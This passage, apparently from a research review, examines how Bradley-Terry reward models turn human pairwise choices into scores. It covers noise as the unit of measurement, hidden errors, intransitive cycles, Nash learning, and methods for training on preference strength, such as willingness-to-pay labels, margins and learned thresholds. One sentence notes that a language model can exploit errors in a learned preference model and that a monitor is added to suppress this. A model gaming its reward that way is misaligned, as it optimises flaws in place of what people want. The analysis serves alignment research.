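The new judge was much more coherent but hardly more accurate. Its agreement with human preferences rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, averaged over five training sets. Agreement didn't fall for any of the five, but the gain is small for a test with about 2,500 human labels. There may also have been little room to improve, because human annotators agreed with each other only 65.7% of the time.

Such a filter would be harder to justify for votes pooled from people. In Condorcet's example, each answer wins once, so the filter would treat all three as tied and delete every majority verdict. This would remove the cycle from the training data, along with all evidence that the raters disagreed. A similar problem arises if developers exclude inconsistent raters. Doing so changed some majority verdicts in Ghafouri and colleagues' data, but that does not show the new verdicts were better.

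The best evidence for using inconsistency comes from asking a judge to reconsider its judgments. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare the importance of grading criteria in pairs. If its judgments were too inconsistent, as measured by the consistency ratio, GPT-4.1 compared all the pairs again with its earlier judgments and reasons in the prompt. The new judgments replaced the old ones only if they were more consistent. Yang and colleagues then measured how often the weighted criteria gave a higher score to the preferred answer in six benchmarks.

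| Method | Average accuracy over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 73.0% |
| Pairwise comparisons, no revision | 74.9% |
| Pairwise comparisons with revision | 75.7% |

Revision improved accuracy by up to 1.4 points on five benchmarks and made no difference on the sixth. But it gave GPT-4.1 a second attempt with more information, which might have helped even without the consistency check. Yang and colleagues also chose the consistency limit separately for each benchmark, which may have favoured their method. A fairer control would have the judge reconsider the same number of randomly chosen matrices, and would keep the new judgments whether or not they were more consistent.

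Developers could run a similar test with human raters. One group would reconsider the judgments that contradict each other most, and another would reconsider the same number of judgments chosen at random. Developers could then compare both sets of revised labels with the raters' later choices on the same answers, keeping the original judgments in case the revisions made things worse. If the first group's labels predicted those choices no better than the second group's, the test would not have shown that the extra consistency is useful for training.

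## Where the Bradley-Terry model gets its cardinal values, and which assumptions are in doubt

The Bradley-Terry model turns choices between pairs of answers into scores, and reinforcement learning treats the gaps between those scores as amounts. A single choice doesn't show how much better one answer is, so the model infers the size of the gap from how often raters choose each answer. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and C to D 90% of the time, the model infers a larger gap between C and D. This works only if raters sometimes disagree or change their minds. If everyone always picked the better answer, any number of choices between the same two answers would show only which one is better.

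### Noise as the unit of measurement

Let u be the value of an answer and s the amount of noise in raters' choices. Then

P(i over j) = σ((u_i − u_j) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The usual Bradley-Terry formula sets s to 1. Solving for the gap gives

(u_i − u_j) / s = ln(P / (1 − P)),

so choices recover only u/s, the value in units of noise. A gap of 1 with noise of 1 leads to a choice rate of 73%, and so does a gap of 3 with noise of 3. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a similar result for a model in which each answer has its own noise level. Multiplying all the values and all the noise levels by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

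If s is the same for every rater and prompt, dividing by it only changes the unit of the scores. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) explains this assumption with a model in which each rater perceives an answer's true value plus a personal bias and always picks the answer that seems better. The randomness comes from which rater sees the pair. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between a rater's biases on the two answers has the same logistic distribution for all prompts, answers and raters.

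On this account, a score gap measures how much raters agree. Suppose 95% of raters slightly prefer a tidier layout on one prompt. On another, 70% think a more cautious answer is far better, while 30% slightly dislike the caution. The score gap is 2.9 for layout and 0.8 for caution. Fang and colleagues make the same point about training on vote shares, where the Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap.

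Noise also depends on how easy a difference is to see. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading. Raters split about evenly in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the two answers in each pair nearly equal scores.

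Xing proves that if the noise can differ for every pair, any scores that put each pair in the right order can fit the choice rates exactly. A rate of 73% could come from a gap of 1 with noise of 1 or a gap of 100 with noise of 100, and collecting more choices would not show which. Hidden differences also increase the number of choices needed to find the order. If raters pick the better answer 52.5% of the time, Xing's lower bound implies that identifying it with 95% reliability takes more than 320 choices. Doubling the noise raises the bound to about 1,300.

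The distance between two fixed quality thresholds could replace noise as the unit. Fang and colleagues add two labels to each answer, one for whether it clears a low threshold and one for whether it clears a high threshold. Suppose one answer clears the low threshold 84% of the time and another clears it 69% of the time, and both clear the high threshold 50% of the time. If the noise is normally distributed, both answers have an average value equal to the high threshold, but the second has twice as much noise. The method requires the thresholds to mean the same thing on every prompt. Fang and colleagues derived their labels from the scores of other reward models and language-model judges, so their results do not show whether people could apply the two thresholds consistently.

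### A spelling slip and a dangerous medical error

Whitfill and Slocum describe two comparisons that raters would decide almost unanimously. In one, the answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling slip. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Suppose raters reject the flawed answer 99% of the time in both cases. Both score gaps are then

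ln(0.99 / 0.01) = ln 99 ≈ 4.6.

A language model trained on these scores gains as much from correcting the slip as from correcting the medical error. If the true values of the two corrections were 0.2 and 100, as in the earlier three-prompt example, the choice rates would be equal only if the medical prompt had 500 times as much noise as the prompt with the slip.

Even if such a large difference in noise is unlikely, careless mistakes could have the same effect. If raters click the wrong answer 1% of the time, however much the answers differ, no choice rate can exceed 99% in the long run, and no gap can exceed 4.6.

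Even without careless mistakes, choices are least informative about the largest score gaps. Choice rates of 99% and 99.9% correspond to gaps of 4.6 and 6.9, but in 100 comparisons, raters would choose the worse answer about once in the first case and usually never in the second. Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because their error bound for score gaps grows as choice rates approach 0 or 1. They recommend comparing answers of similar quality.

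Raters may also find the medical error harder to spot than the spelling mistake. If only 60% of them reject the dangerous answer, the reward gap is 0.41, and correcting the spelling counts 11 times as much as correcting the medical error.

This matters less when important differences are also easy to see. They often are, as when an answer ignores the question and is both much worse and obviously worse. The Bradley-Terry model is least reliable when the importance of a difference doesn't match how easy it is to see, as with convincing factual errors, which are serious but hard to notice.

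### Learning strength from one choice per pair

Most datasets record only one choice for each pair, so researchers can't observe how often raters would choose each answer. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. A typical reward-model dataset with N answers has N/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each answer would take at least on the order of N log N.

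The reward model therefore has to learn strength by generalizing across pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can work. A single choice on its own would push the score gap towards infinity, because the training penalty keeps falling as the gap grows. But a neural network tends to give similar answers similar scores, so it cannot fit each pair separately. If the data contain 100 different pairs in which one answer has a spelling mistake, and the clean answer wins 99 times, the gap for such mistakes should settle near 4.6.

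The reward gap therefore depends on the choice rate across pairs that the network treats as similar. If the network does not distinguish serious medical errors from harmless inaccuracies, it will give both the same gap.

Kaufmann and colleagues used simulated data with known values to test how much strength such a model learns. The gaps between Bradley-Terry scores correlated with the true gaps, even when the simulated raters never made mistakes. The model can therefore learn strength without noise, because the order of many answers with shared features also limits how far apart their values can be. For example, if value is a sum of features and an answer with one good feature beats an answer with two others, the first feature must be worth more than the other two combined. But the simulated choices followed the same noise rule for every pair, so the experiment did not test what happens when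 some differences are harder to see.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that a set of scores is determined, apart from a shared constant, only if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so no such chain connects different prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a dataset comparing poems only with poems and code only with code provides no basis for comparing scores across the two. A different constant for each prompt would be harmless, but with different units, score differences could not be compared across prompts. Poems and code have the same unit only if the noise is the same for both, or if the network happens to carry the right scale over from one to the other.

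Sun and colleagues found that comparing answers to different prompts improved their reward models, especially when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality. However, their labels came from another reward model that already scored every answer on one scale. People may find it hard to say whether a poem is better than an explanation of tax law. Even if they can, choosing the better answer doesn't show which of two improvements matters more.

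### Reported ratios and choice rates

If "three times as good" means that the better answer's v, the exponential of its score, is three times the other's, then the odds of choosing the better answer are 3 to 1, so raters should choose it 75% of the time.

| Reported ratio | Odds, taken literally | Predicted choice rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 9 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
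| 99 | 99 to 1 | 99% |

On this reading, if raters choose a corrected answer over the same answer with a spelling mistake 99% of the time, they should call the corrected answer 99 times as good, but few people would.

Loudness shows how far apart the two scales can be. By Stevens's exponent, a tone must be about 10 decibels more intense to seem twice as loud, while the smallest difference people can hear is about 1 decibel. Suppose listeners pick the louder tone with odds of 3 to 1 when the difference is 1 decibel, and that the odds triple with each further decibel. The odds for a tone twice as loud are then 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1, instead of 2 to 1. Multiplying the log of the reported ratio by a constant could still give the score gap, but the constant here would be about 16, so treating the reported ratio as the odds would make the gap far too small.

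There is little evidence about the link for AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same answer again 74% of the time after saying "much better" and 59% after saying "slightly better". If all pairs with the same grade have the same choice rate p, and the two attempts are independent, the chance of repeating a choice is p² + (1 − p)². The choice rates would then be 85% and 71%, which correspond to Bradley-Terry score gaps of 1.7 and 0.9. The gap for "much better" would be about twice the gap for "slightly better", but with only 75 comparisons, the true ratio could be very different.

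Kaufmann and colleagues compared two signals of preference strength in a dataset where four people judged each pair and also said whether their preference was slight or clear. Using agreement among the four as the signal raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model. Using the stated grades raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. People may report strength poorly, but agreement also combines four judgments, while each grade comes from one person. The method could also learn only from pairs with different grades, so it could not use all the data.

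Whitfill and Slocum found that a model trained on raters' willingness to pay predicted those amounts more accurately than a model trained on choices, though it had the advantage of training on the same kind of label it had to predict. They also argue that the Bradley-Terry model implies a logistic distribution of these amounts, which their data did not show. But Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise in choices on a given pair, not a logistic distribution of improvements across pairs.

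### Reference effects and failed multiplicativity

Reference effects are mainly a problem for reported numbers. A constant bias or a changed exponent affects how much better one answer seems than another, but not which one the rater chooses. Binary comparisons also have no assigned number that could raise or lower the judgment.

Choices can be biased in other ways. Some raters may favour whichever answer appears first, though randomizing the order largely cancels this out. A general preference for a familiar format is harder to detect. Xing shows that if each answer gets a fixed bonus for its format, the choices can fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, with the bonus included in the score. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the scores measure quality, just as consistency in a comparison matrix doesn't prove that its ratios are correct.

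Failed multiplicativity does not contradict the Bradley-Terry model either. Suppose A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, so A scores 2 higher than C. If a rater says "three times as good" whenever the gap is between 0.5 and 3, all three reports are 3, which fails Saaty's consistency test. The same rater can still choose the higher-scoring item at rates of 73%, 73% and 88%, which fit the model exactly. The failed test is a reason not to train on the logarithms of the reported numbers, but it is not evidence about the choices.

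The Bradley-Terry model does require the odds of choices to multiply, and this can fail even when there are no intransitive cycles. The following choice rates are based on an example by Xing, in which A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0:

| Comparison | True gap | Raters choose the better answer | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
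| A over C | 2 | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |

In each pair, most raters choose the better answer. The first two rows imply odds of 11 to 1 for A over C, but the actual odds are only 1.5 to 1 because A's advantage over C is hard to see. If raters see each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B above A even though most raters prefer A when they compare the two directly.

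Collecting three times as many comparisons of A with B would put A first again. So the scores depend on which answers raters compare, much as magnitude estimates depend on the reference item. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a reward model's scores depend on the distribution of answers in its training data.

Xing used votes from Chatbot Arena to test whether the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B multiplied by the odds of preferring B to C. Excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained, while sampling noise alone would be expected to leave 2.5% (p = 0.008).

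This is evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, but the departure is small. Using single scores loses about 0.001 bits of information per vote after allowing for noise. The votes also come from many people and prompts, so pooling them could explain the result, and Xing does not claim to have shown that limited attention caused it. But a reward model learns from individual prompts, and averaging over prompts could hide larger departures on some of them.

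### Stable cycles and pooled cycles

Stable cycles, including those that come from switching criteria, contradict the Bradley-Terry model. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C, so no set of scores can also represent a preference for C over A, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes. Occasional cycles from slips or near-ties don't contradict the model, because it predicts some of them.

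When pooling raters produces a cycle, the model's scores don't show it. In Condorcet's example, each majority is two to one, and the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. The average training penalty is 0.69, barely above the 0.64 it would be if the model predicted the two-to-one splits exactly. A developer looking only at the penalty could easily overlook the cycle.

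Small differences between such scores can still decide what a language model learns. Munos and colleagues imagine three types of people who each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent. Suppose 30% prefer answer 2 to answer 1, 35% prefer answer 1 to answer 3, and 35% prefer answer 3 to answer 2. If raters see each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.03 for answer 1, −0.03 for answer 2 and 0 for answer 3. A language model that maximizes the score will always give answer 1, even though a randomly chosen person picks answer 2 over it 65% of the time. If the first type grew to slightly more than a third of the population, the model would always give answer 2. In practice, training usually limits how far a language model can change, which would soften this effect because gaps of 0.03 provide little reward for changing.

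Collecting more pairwise choices would not reveal the three types. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences in a population, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three answers.

For individual raters, unequal noise may be a bigger problem than cycles. Bozóki and colleagues found cycles in only 0.7% of their students' triads, but unequal noise could distort score gaps even for raters who never produce a cycle.

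### When the right order is enough

Such criticisms matter less if, as Sun and colleagues argue, a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. Correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several answers, but not for trade-offs between prompts. The argument also assumes that raters are more likely to choose correctly when the difference in value is larger. In Xing's example, raters choose correctly 88% of the time when the difference is 1 but only 60% when it is 2. Hidden errors can therefore make even the ranking unreliable.

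Sun and colleagues compared the Bradley-Terry model with a simpler classifier in more than 12,000 experimental runs. The classifier takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and the predicted log odds of winning are the answer's score. The classifier was generally better at picking the best of 500 answers, although the Bradley-Terry model had an advantage when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

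These results suggest that developers do not need the Bradley-Terry formula to pick good answers. But the labels came from another reward model, with errors simulated by the same noise rule for every prompt. Picking the best answer to a prompt also tests only whether the model ranks the answers correctly. The experiments therefore support the defence where it was already strong, but do not show whether the gaps are accurate enough for trade-offs between prompts.

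### Changing how people choose

Developers could teach raters to choose the way a formula predicts, rather than look for a formula that fits how raters already choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle drives around a grid to reach a goal. Participants learned how the game awards points and then chose between two short paths at a time.

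One formula for these choices assumes that people compare the points collected along each path. A second assumes that they compare how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions. Both convert the difference into a probability with the same logistic function as the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows whether each intervention moved people's choices towards the intended formula.

| Intervention | Points collected | Quality of decisions |
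|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number for each path | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to use the formula | Yes | Yes |
| Training them in one game and testing them in another | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | Yes, slightly | No significant effect |

The first intervention had 39 to 43 people per group, and the others had only 9 or 10. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reworded the question "Which path do you prefer?" to, for example, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" Most interventions also led to better reward functions, but training people to compare points collected led to worse ones when the game stayed the same. In a version of the game with random events, one new wording significantly shifted choices towards a formula it was not meant to encourage.

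The study shows that instructions can change which quantity people compare, but not that instructions can make noise equal across prompts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scaled the points to best fit each set of choices, because multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as changing the noise. They expect their methods to matter mainly for tasks with many steps. For single answers from a language model, the formulas they compared largely coincide.

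Xing suggests helping raters notice more differences, for example by giving them more time, better information or AI assistance. This should increase the score gap for a hidden medical error. But once 99% of raters notice and reject the error, its score gap is the same as that of an obvious spelling mistake that 99% also reject.

### Models without a single score

Cycles have led some researchers to replace the single score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes the general preference model, which represents each answer by a list of numbers. In the simplest case there are two numbers, a and b, and the preference for answer i over answer j is

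S(i, j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j.

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of S, and σ(S) converts the preference into a choice probability. If b is 1 for every answer, S is a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. But if three answers are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with S = 0.87, a probability of 70%, so the preferences form a cycle.

To compare K answers, the general preference model processes each answer once, whereas models that take two answers as input need on the order of K² evaluations. But when preferences form a cycle, there may be no best answer, so training needs a goal other than maximizing a score.

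Munos and colleagues propose Nash learning, which aims to train a language model that no other model beats more than half the time. For the three types of people described above, the solution gives answers 1 and 2 with probability 35% each and answer 3 with probability 30%. Small changes in the population then change these probabilities slightly, instead of causing a sudden switch from one answer to another.

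Nash learning requires more work during training because a preference model has to compare the language model's answers with those of an opponent, such as a mixture of the current model and its starting point. Munos and colleagues tested several versions on text summarization, with a large language model as the judge. The best version beat a standard RLHF model in 60% of comparisons, while some others lost to the RLHF model. Munos and colleagues caution that the methods relied on different learned models, so the experiment does not show which approach is better.

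A language model can still exploit errors in the learned preferences after the single score is removed. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on the general preference model, adds a monitor that adjusts training to suppress this.

An accurate preference model also does not measure how strongly raters prefer one response to another. If raters reject both the spelling slip and the dangerous advice 99% of the time, the model predicts 99% for both. Nash learning then averages the probability of winning over prompts, so in the earlier three-prompt example it would favour Model B despite the medical error. Xing notes that a preference model of this kind may predict cyclic choices correctly without revealing the underlying differences in value.

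Raters could supply some of the cardinal information by comparing improvements across prompts. They would only need to say whether correcting the medical error matters more than correcting the spelling slip, without reporting ratios. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Suppes and Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, such comparisons determine values on an interval scale.

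## Methods and results of training on cardinal judgments

Whitfill and Slocum tried the most direct way to measure how much an improvement matters, which is to ask people how much money a better answer is worth. They then trained language models on the amounts. Other researchers have used grades, response times or comparisons between preferences, which are easier for raters to provide but give less information about the size of an improvement.

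### Paying for a better answer

Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. For each pair, the rater picked the better answer and stated the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one. Raters reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than only picking the better answer.

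No money changed hands, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. If people overstate every amount by the same factor, only the unit changes. But if they overstate more for serious topics such as medicine than for style, the trade-offs change too.

Whitfill and Slocum also tried collecting labels without money, by assigning a value of 1 to a reference improvement and asking raters to value other improvements relative to it. This is magnitude estimation with a reference item, except that raters judge improvements instead of answers. Whitfill and Slocum pooled these labels with the money labels to get a larger dataset, without comparing the two. They did not test a different reference improvement or check whether the amounts for A over B and B over C add up to the amount for A over C, so their data provide no evidence on reference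 effects or consistency.

Only one rater judged each pair in the training data. On a small separate set, raters agreed about 67% of the time. Raters earned bonuses for agreement, which gave them a reason to guess what others would say.

To train on an amount w, Whitfill and Slocum replace the Bradley-Terry penalty with a squared error:

(r_better − r_worse − w)².

If the two scores start out equal, the squared error pushes them apart 30 times as strongly for a label of $6 as for a label of 20 cents. The Bradley-Terry penalty would push equally hard in both cases. The squared error also stops widening the gap once the gap equals w. Whitfill and Slocum built this error into direct preference optimization (DPO) and called the result cardinal DPO.

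### What the theorems assume

In Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem, two developers with identical labels prefer different models. The proof assumes that every label correctly records which answer is better, so it does not cover noisy choices. With noisy choices, how often people choose one answer over another can reveal the size of the quality gap between them, if the noise is the same on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum's argument against the Bradley-Terry model relies on their example of the spelling slip and the dangerous medical advice, which is weaker than a proof.

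A second theorem shows that with enough money labels, training with squared error always leads to the best available model. The theorem assumes that each amount equals the true gain in value, which an experiment would have to establish. It also assumes that the values of different prompts add up, so it does not apply to a developer who would reject any risk of a dangerous answer, whatever the benefits elsewhere.

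### Do the amounts contradict the Bradley-Terry model?

The amounts had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, but the Bradley-Terry model doesn't specify how improvements vary across pairs. If a dataset contained only improvements worth exactly 1 or 3, a plot of the amounts would have two spikes, but the judgments would still fit the model perfectly if raters chose the better answer 73% of the time when the improvement was 1 and 95% of the time when it was 3. Testing for logistic noise would require many judgments of the same pair, and the training data have only one judgment per pair.

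Whitfill and Slocum's model trained on amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 55.92% less squared error than their model trained on choices. Part of this difference may come from the units, because Bradley-Terry scores are in units of noise and the amounts are not.

Giving both sets of numbers the same spread would not solve the problem. If the labels and predictions both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.3, the average squared error is 1.4, which is worse than predicting 0 for every pair. Multiplying all the predictions by 0.3 lowers the error to 0.91, a drop of 35%, although it adds no new information. Squared-error training learns this multiplier automatically, but training on choices does not optimize for it.

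Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the money labels for training to match the spread of Bradley-Terry scores, but they report no best-fitting multiplier for the comparison. A fairer test would fit a multiplier for each model on separate data, or compare correlations. The model trained on amounts might still perform better, but its margin cannot be determined from the published figure.

### Three experiments

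In the first experiment, raters compared two "models" that differed on only three prompts. They chose the better answer to each prompt, stated their willingness to pay, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training adjusted a single number, the share of each model in a mixture. A method succeeded if it gave the larger share to the model the rater preferred.

Cardinal DPO succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. The two methods favoured different models in only 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the rater preferred cardinal DPO's model in 32 of these, preferred ordinary DPO's in 4, and was indifferent in the other 12.

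This is the best evidence that stated amounts contain usable information about trade-offs, because the raters' overall preferences provide a separate check. The check is only partly independent, because raters who have just put $5 on one prompt and $1 on each of the others may choose a model to match. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, which could have exaggerated the effect.

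In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the raters. Cardinal DPO trained on the exact gaps between its scores, while ordinary DPO trained only on which answer scored higher. The same reward model then scored the results. Cardinal DPO raised the average reward about 50% more, and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage came mainly from pairs with medium or large gaps. The experiment shows what perfect cardinal labels could achieve, but the simulated rater had no noise, no reference effects and no trouble with numbers.

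The third experiment used the human labels to train a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. In the table, "agreement" is the share of new pairs on which the trained model favoured the same answer as the rater.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Agreement, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agreement, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
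| Agreement on differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement on differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

(Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated importance and sorted the differences into substance and style.)

This pattern would be expected if the amounts shift effort from style to substance. But overall agreement was barely better than chance with either method, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error. The results also depended heavily on β, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. At β = 0.01, agreement was 50.0% for DPO and 65.0% for cardinal DPO. At β = 0.25, it was 34.0% for both, which is worse than chance. Cardinal DPO did at least as well as DPO at all three settings of β, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

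The Arena-Hard result is a relative gain of 55%, but both models lost more than 90% of their comparisons with the reference model. Comparisons with a model that wins almost every time provide little information about the difference between two weaker ones. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods scored within half a percentage point of each other.

### Grades as margins and weights

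Many developers already collect grades such as "slightly better", which could be used without asking raters for amounts. An early method, in *Llama 2* (2023), subtracts a margin m from the score gap before calculating the Bradley-Terry penalty:

−log σ(r_better − r_worse − m).

Meta's developers set the margin m to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". They also tried margins a third as large. Both versions treat the grades as equally spaced, and developers have to choose the spacing themselves.

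The larger margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but lowered it slightly on the closest pairs, from 54.5% to 54.3%. They also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which the formula may explain. If raters call one kind of answer "significantly better" than another in 95% of similar pairs and say the reverse in the rest, the score gap settles at 2.9 without a margin and at about 5.9 with a margin of 3. With the margin, the gap therefore no longer represents the odds of a choice.

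*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin from its next generation of models because the benefit shrank as the data grew. Lambert notes that no method of using preference strength has become standard.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) compared several approaches on the same prompts and answers. Raters scored each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then graded which of two answers was better on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Differences between the helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the grades. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one 45.5% of the time, so the comparisons added detail that the ratings lacked.

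Agreement on the grades, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, was 0.49. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.88 by keeping only the three most similar grades for each pair and removing pairs whose remaining grades were far apart or averaged close to zero. Part of the rise is automatic, because this procedure selects for agreement. It also removes many of the weakest preferences.

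Besides the margin method, they tested a scaled loss, which multiplies the penalty by the grade:

−m log σ(r_better − r_worse).

This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data. It makes no assumption about how large the score gap should be. In the example with 95% agreement, the gap would still settle at 2.9 if the network could fit those pairs separately. The grade only determines which pairs take priority when the network cannot fit them all.

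On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher, the scaled loss scored 92.7, compared with 91.5 for both the plain and margin losses. A model trained to predict the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and starting the scaled training from that model raised the score to 93.7. Training on ratings and training on preferences work about equally well, and combining them may work slightly better. When Wang and colleagues trained language models with the DPO versions of the three losses, the differences were within the margin of error.

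A perfect answer gets the top helpfulness rating whether the question is about a spelling or a drug dose. The largest possible gap between two answers' ratings is therefore the same on both prompts, and RewardBench cannot detect this weakness.

### Learned thresholds and soft labels

*Beyond Binary Preferences* replaces the hand-picked margins with thresholds that training estimates from the data. It assumes that a rater perceives the score gap plus logistic noise and reports the grade whose range contains the result. If s is the score gap and a grade covers the range from ζ₁ to ζ₂, its probability is

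σ(ζ₂ − s) − σ(ζ₁ − s).

Suppose "slightly better" covers 0.5 to 2, and "much better" covers everything above 2. With a score gap of 1, raters would say "slightly better" 35% of the time and "much better" 27% of the time. The rest of the time, they would call the answers equal or prefer the worse one. The ranges need not be equally wide, so the method does not assume equal steps between grades.

Decision analysts use the same idea in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026), where a person shows the size of a gap with a number of cards. Free thresholds can fit any rule the person uses to turn strength of preference into a number, provided stronger preferences get more cards. Developers could treat "twice as good" and "three times as good" as ordered labels that do not have to multiply correctly, and estimate their meaning in training.

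But the thresholds must mean the same thing for every rater and prompt. In one test, performance hardly changed even when the researchers shifted all the grades by one level, because the thresholds could adjust. A single set of thresholds could not adjust to raters who each shift their grades differently.

Learned thresholds had a higher average RewardBench score than the margin, scaled and soft-label methods in three of six combinations of dataset and base model. In a separate comparison with the plain Bradley-Terry model, they reduced ranking errors from 433 to 282. The average score gap on those errors also fell by 87%, from 3.8 to 0.5. The comparison of score gaps has the same problem as Whitfill and Slocum's error comparison, because each model's scores have their own unit. The researchers also deliberately kept the thresholds small, which would tend to shrink the scores.

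Soft labels treat a grade as the share of people who would prefer one answer to the other. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. Training then uses 0.75 as the target probability, so the gap between the two answers' scores should settle at ln 3, or 1.10. The method assumes that raters' estimates of this share are correct on average.

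Even if they are, the label measures agreement, not importance, so correcting the spelling slip and correcting the dangerous medical advice would both get a label close to 1. Liu and colleagues also simulated their labels with a reward model in a way that guaranteed the assumption would hold. With human grades, the results in *Beyond Binary Preferences* were erratic. Soft labels had the lowest average of the four methods in four of the six combinations and the highest in one.

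### Using only the order of strengths

A rater may be able to say which of two preferences is stronger but not how strong either one is. ResponseRank, developed by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses only the order of preference strengths. It groups comparisons, for example by rater, and ranks those in each group by a signal of strength. The signal could be response time, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference.

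Training then looks for scores that make the ranking likely. Suppose one comparison in a group has a score gap of 2 and another has a gap of 1. The model places an artificial comparison with a gap of 0 at the bottom. The probability that the comparison with the gap of 2 comes first and the one with the gap of 1 comes second is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.49.

The reverse order has a probability of 0.22, so observing it would make the two gaps closer in size and eventually reverse which one is larger. When a group has only one comparison, the formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry model.

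ResponseRank never compares one rater's response times with another's, so slow and fast raters can both contribute. In simulations with response times, it matched the plain Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. Response times were not useful on real text comparisons, but raters also had to give reasons and fill in other categories, which may have hidden the link between response time and preference strength. Agreement among four raters worked much better than response times, but it has the same limitation as soft labels.

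In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ask directly which of two preferences is stronger. The two pairs of answers can come from different prompts. Training uses the score gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. For example, if the weaker pair has a gap of 1.5, the penalty pushes the stronger pair's gap above 1.5.

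Chittepu and colleagues tested this with AI judgments, not on people. In one experiment they took the order from differences between AI-generated ratings, and in another they asked GPT-4.1, which agreed with that order 75% of the time. One version of their method raised accuracy on new pairs from 71% to 80%, but random strength labels raised it slightly more, so the gain probably came from how often each pair appeared in training. The version that drew pairs at random did not have this problem.

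| Method | Source of the strength labels | Test | Plain method → method with strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, *Llama 2* | Human grades | New human choices | 62.5% → 63.0% with small margins, 62.9% with large |
| Margin, Wang and colleagues | Human grades | RewardBench | 91.5 → 91.5 |
| Scaled loss, Wang and colleagues | Human grades | RewardBench | 91.5 → 92.7 |
| Learned thresholds, *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Human grades | RewardBench | 433 errors → 282 errors |
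| Soft labels with five levels, Liu and colleagues | Simulated | RewardBench | 76.7% → 81.0% (Llama), 82.4% → 85.8% (Gemma) |
| ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues | Agreement among four people | RewardBench 2 | +3.0 points |
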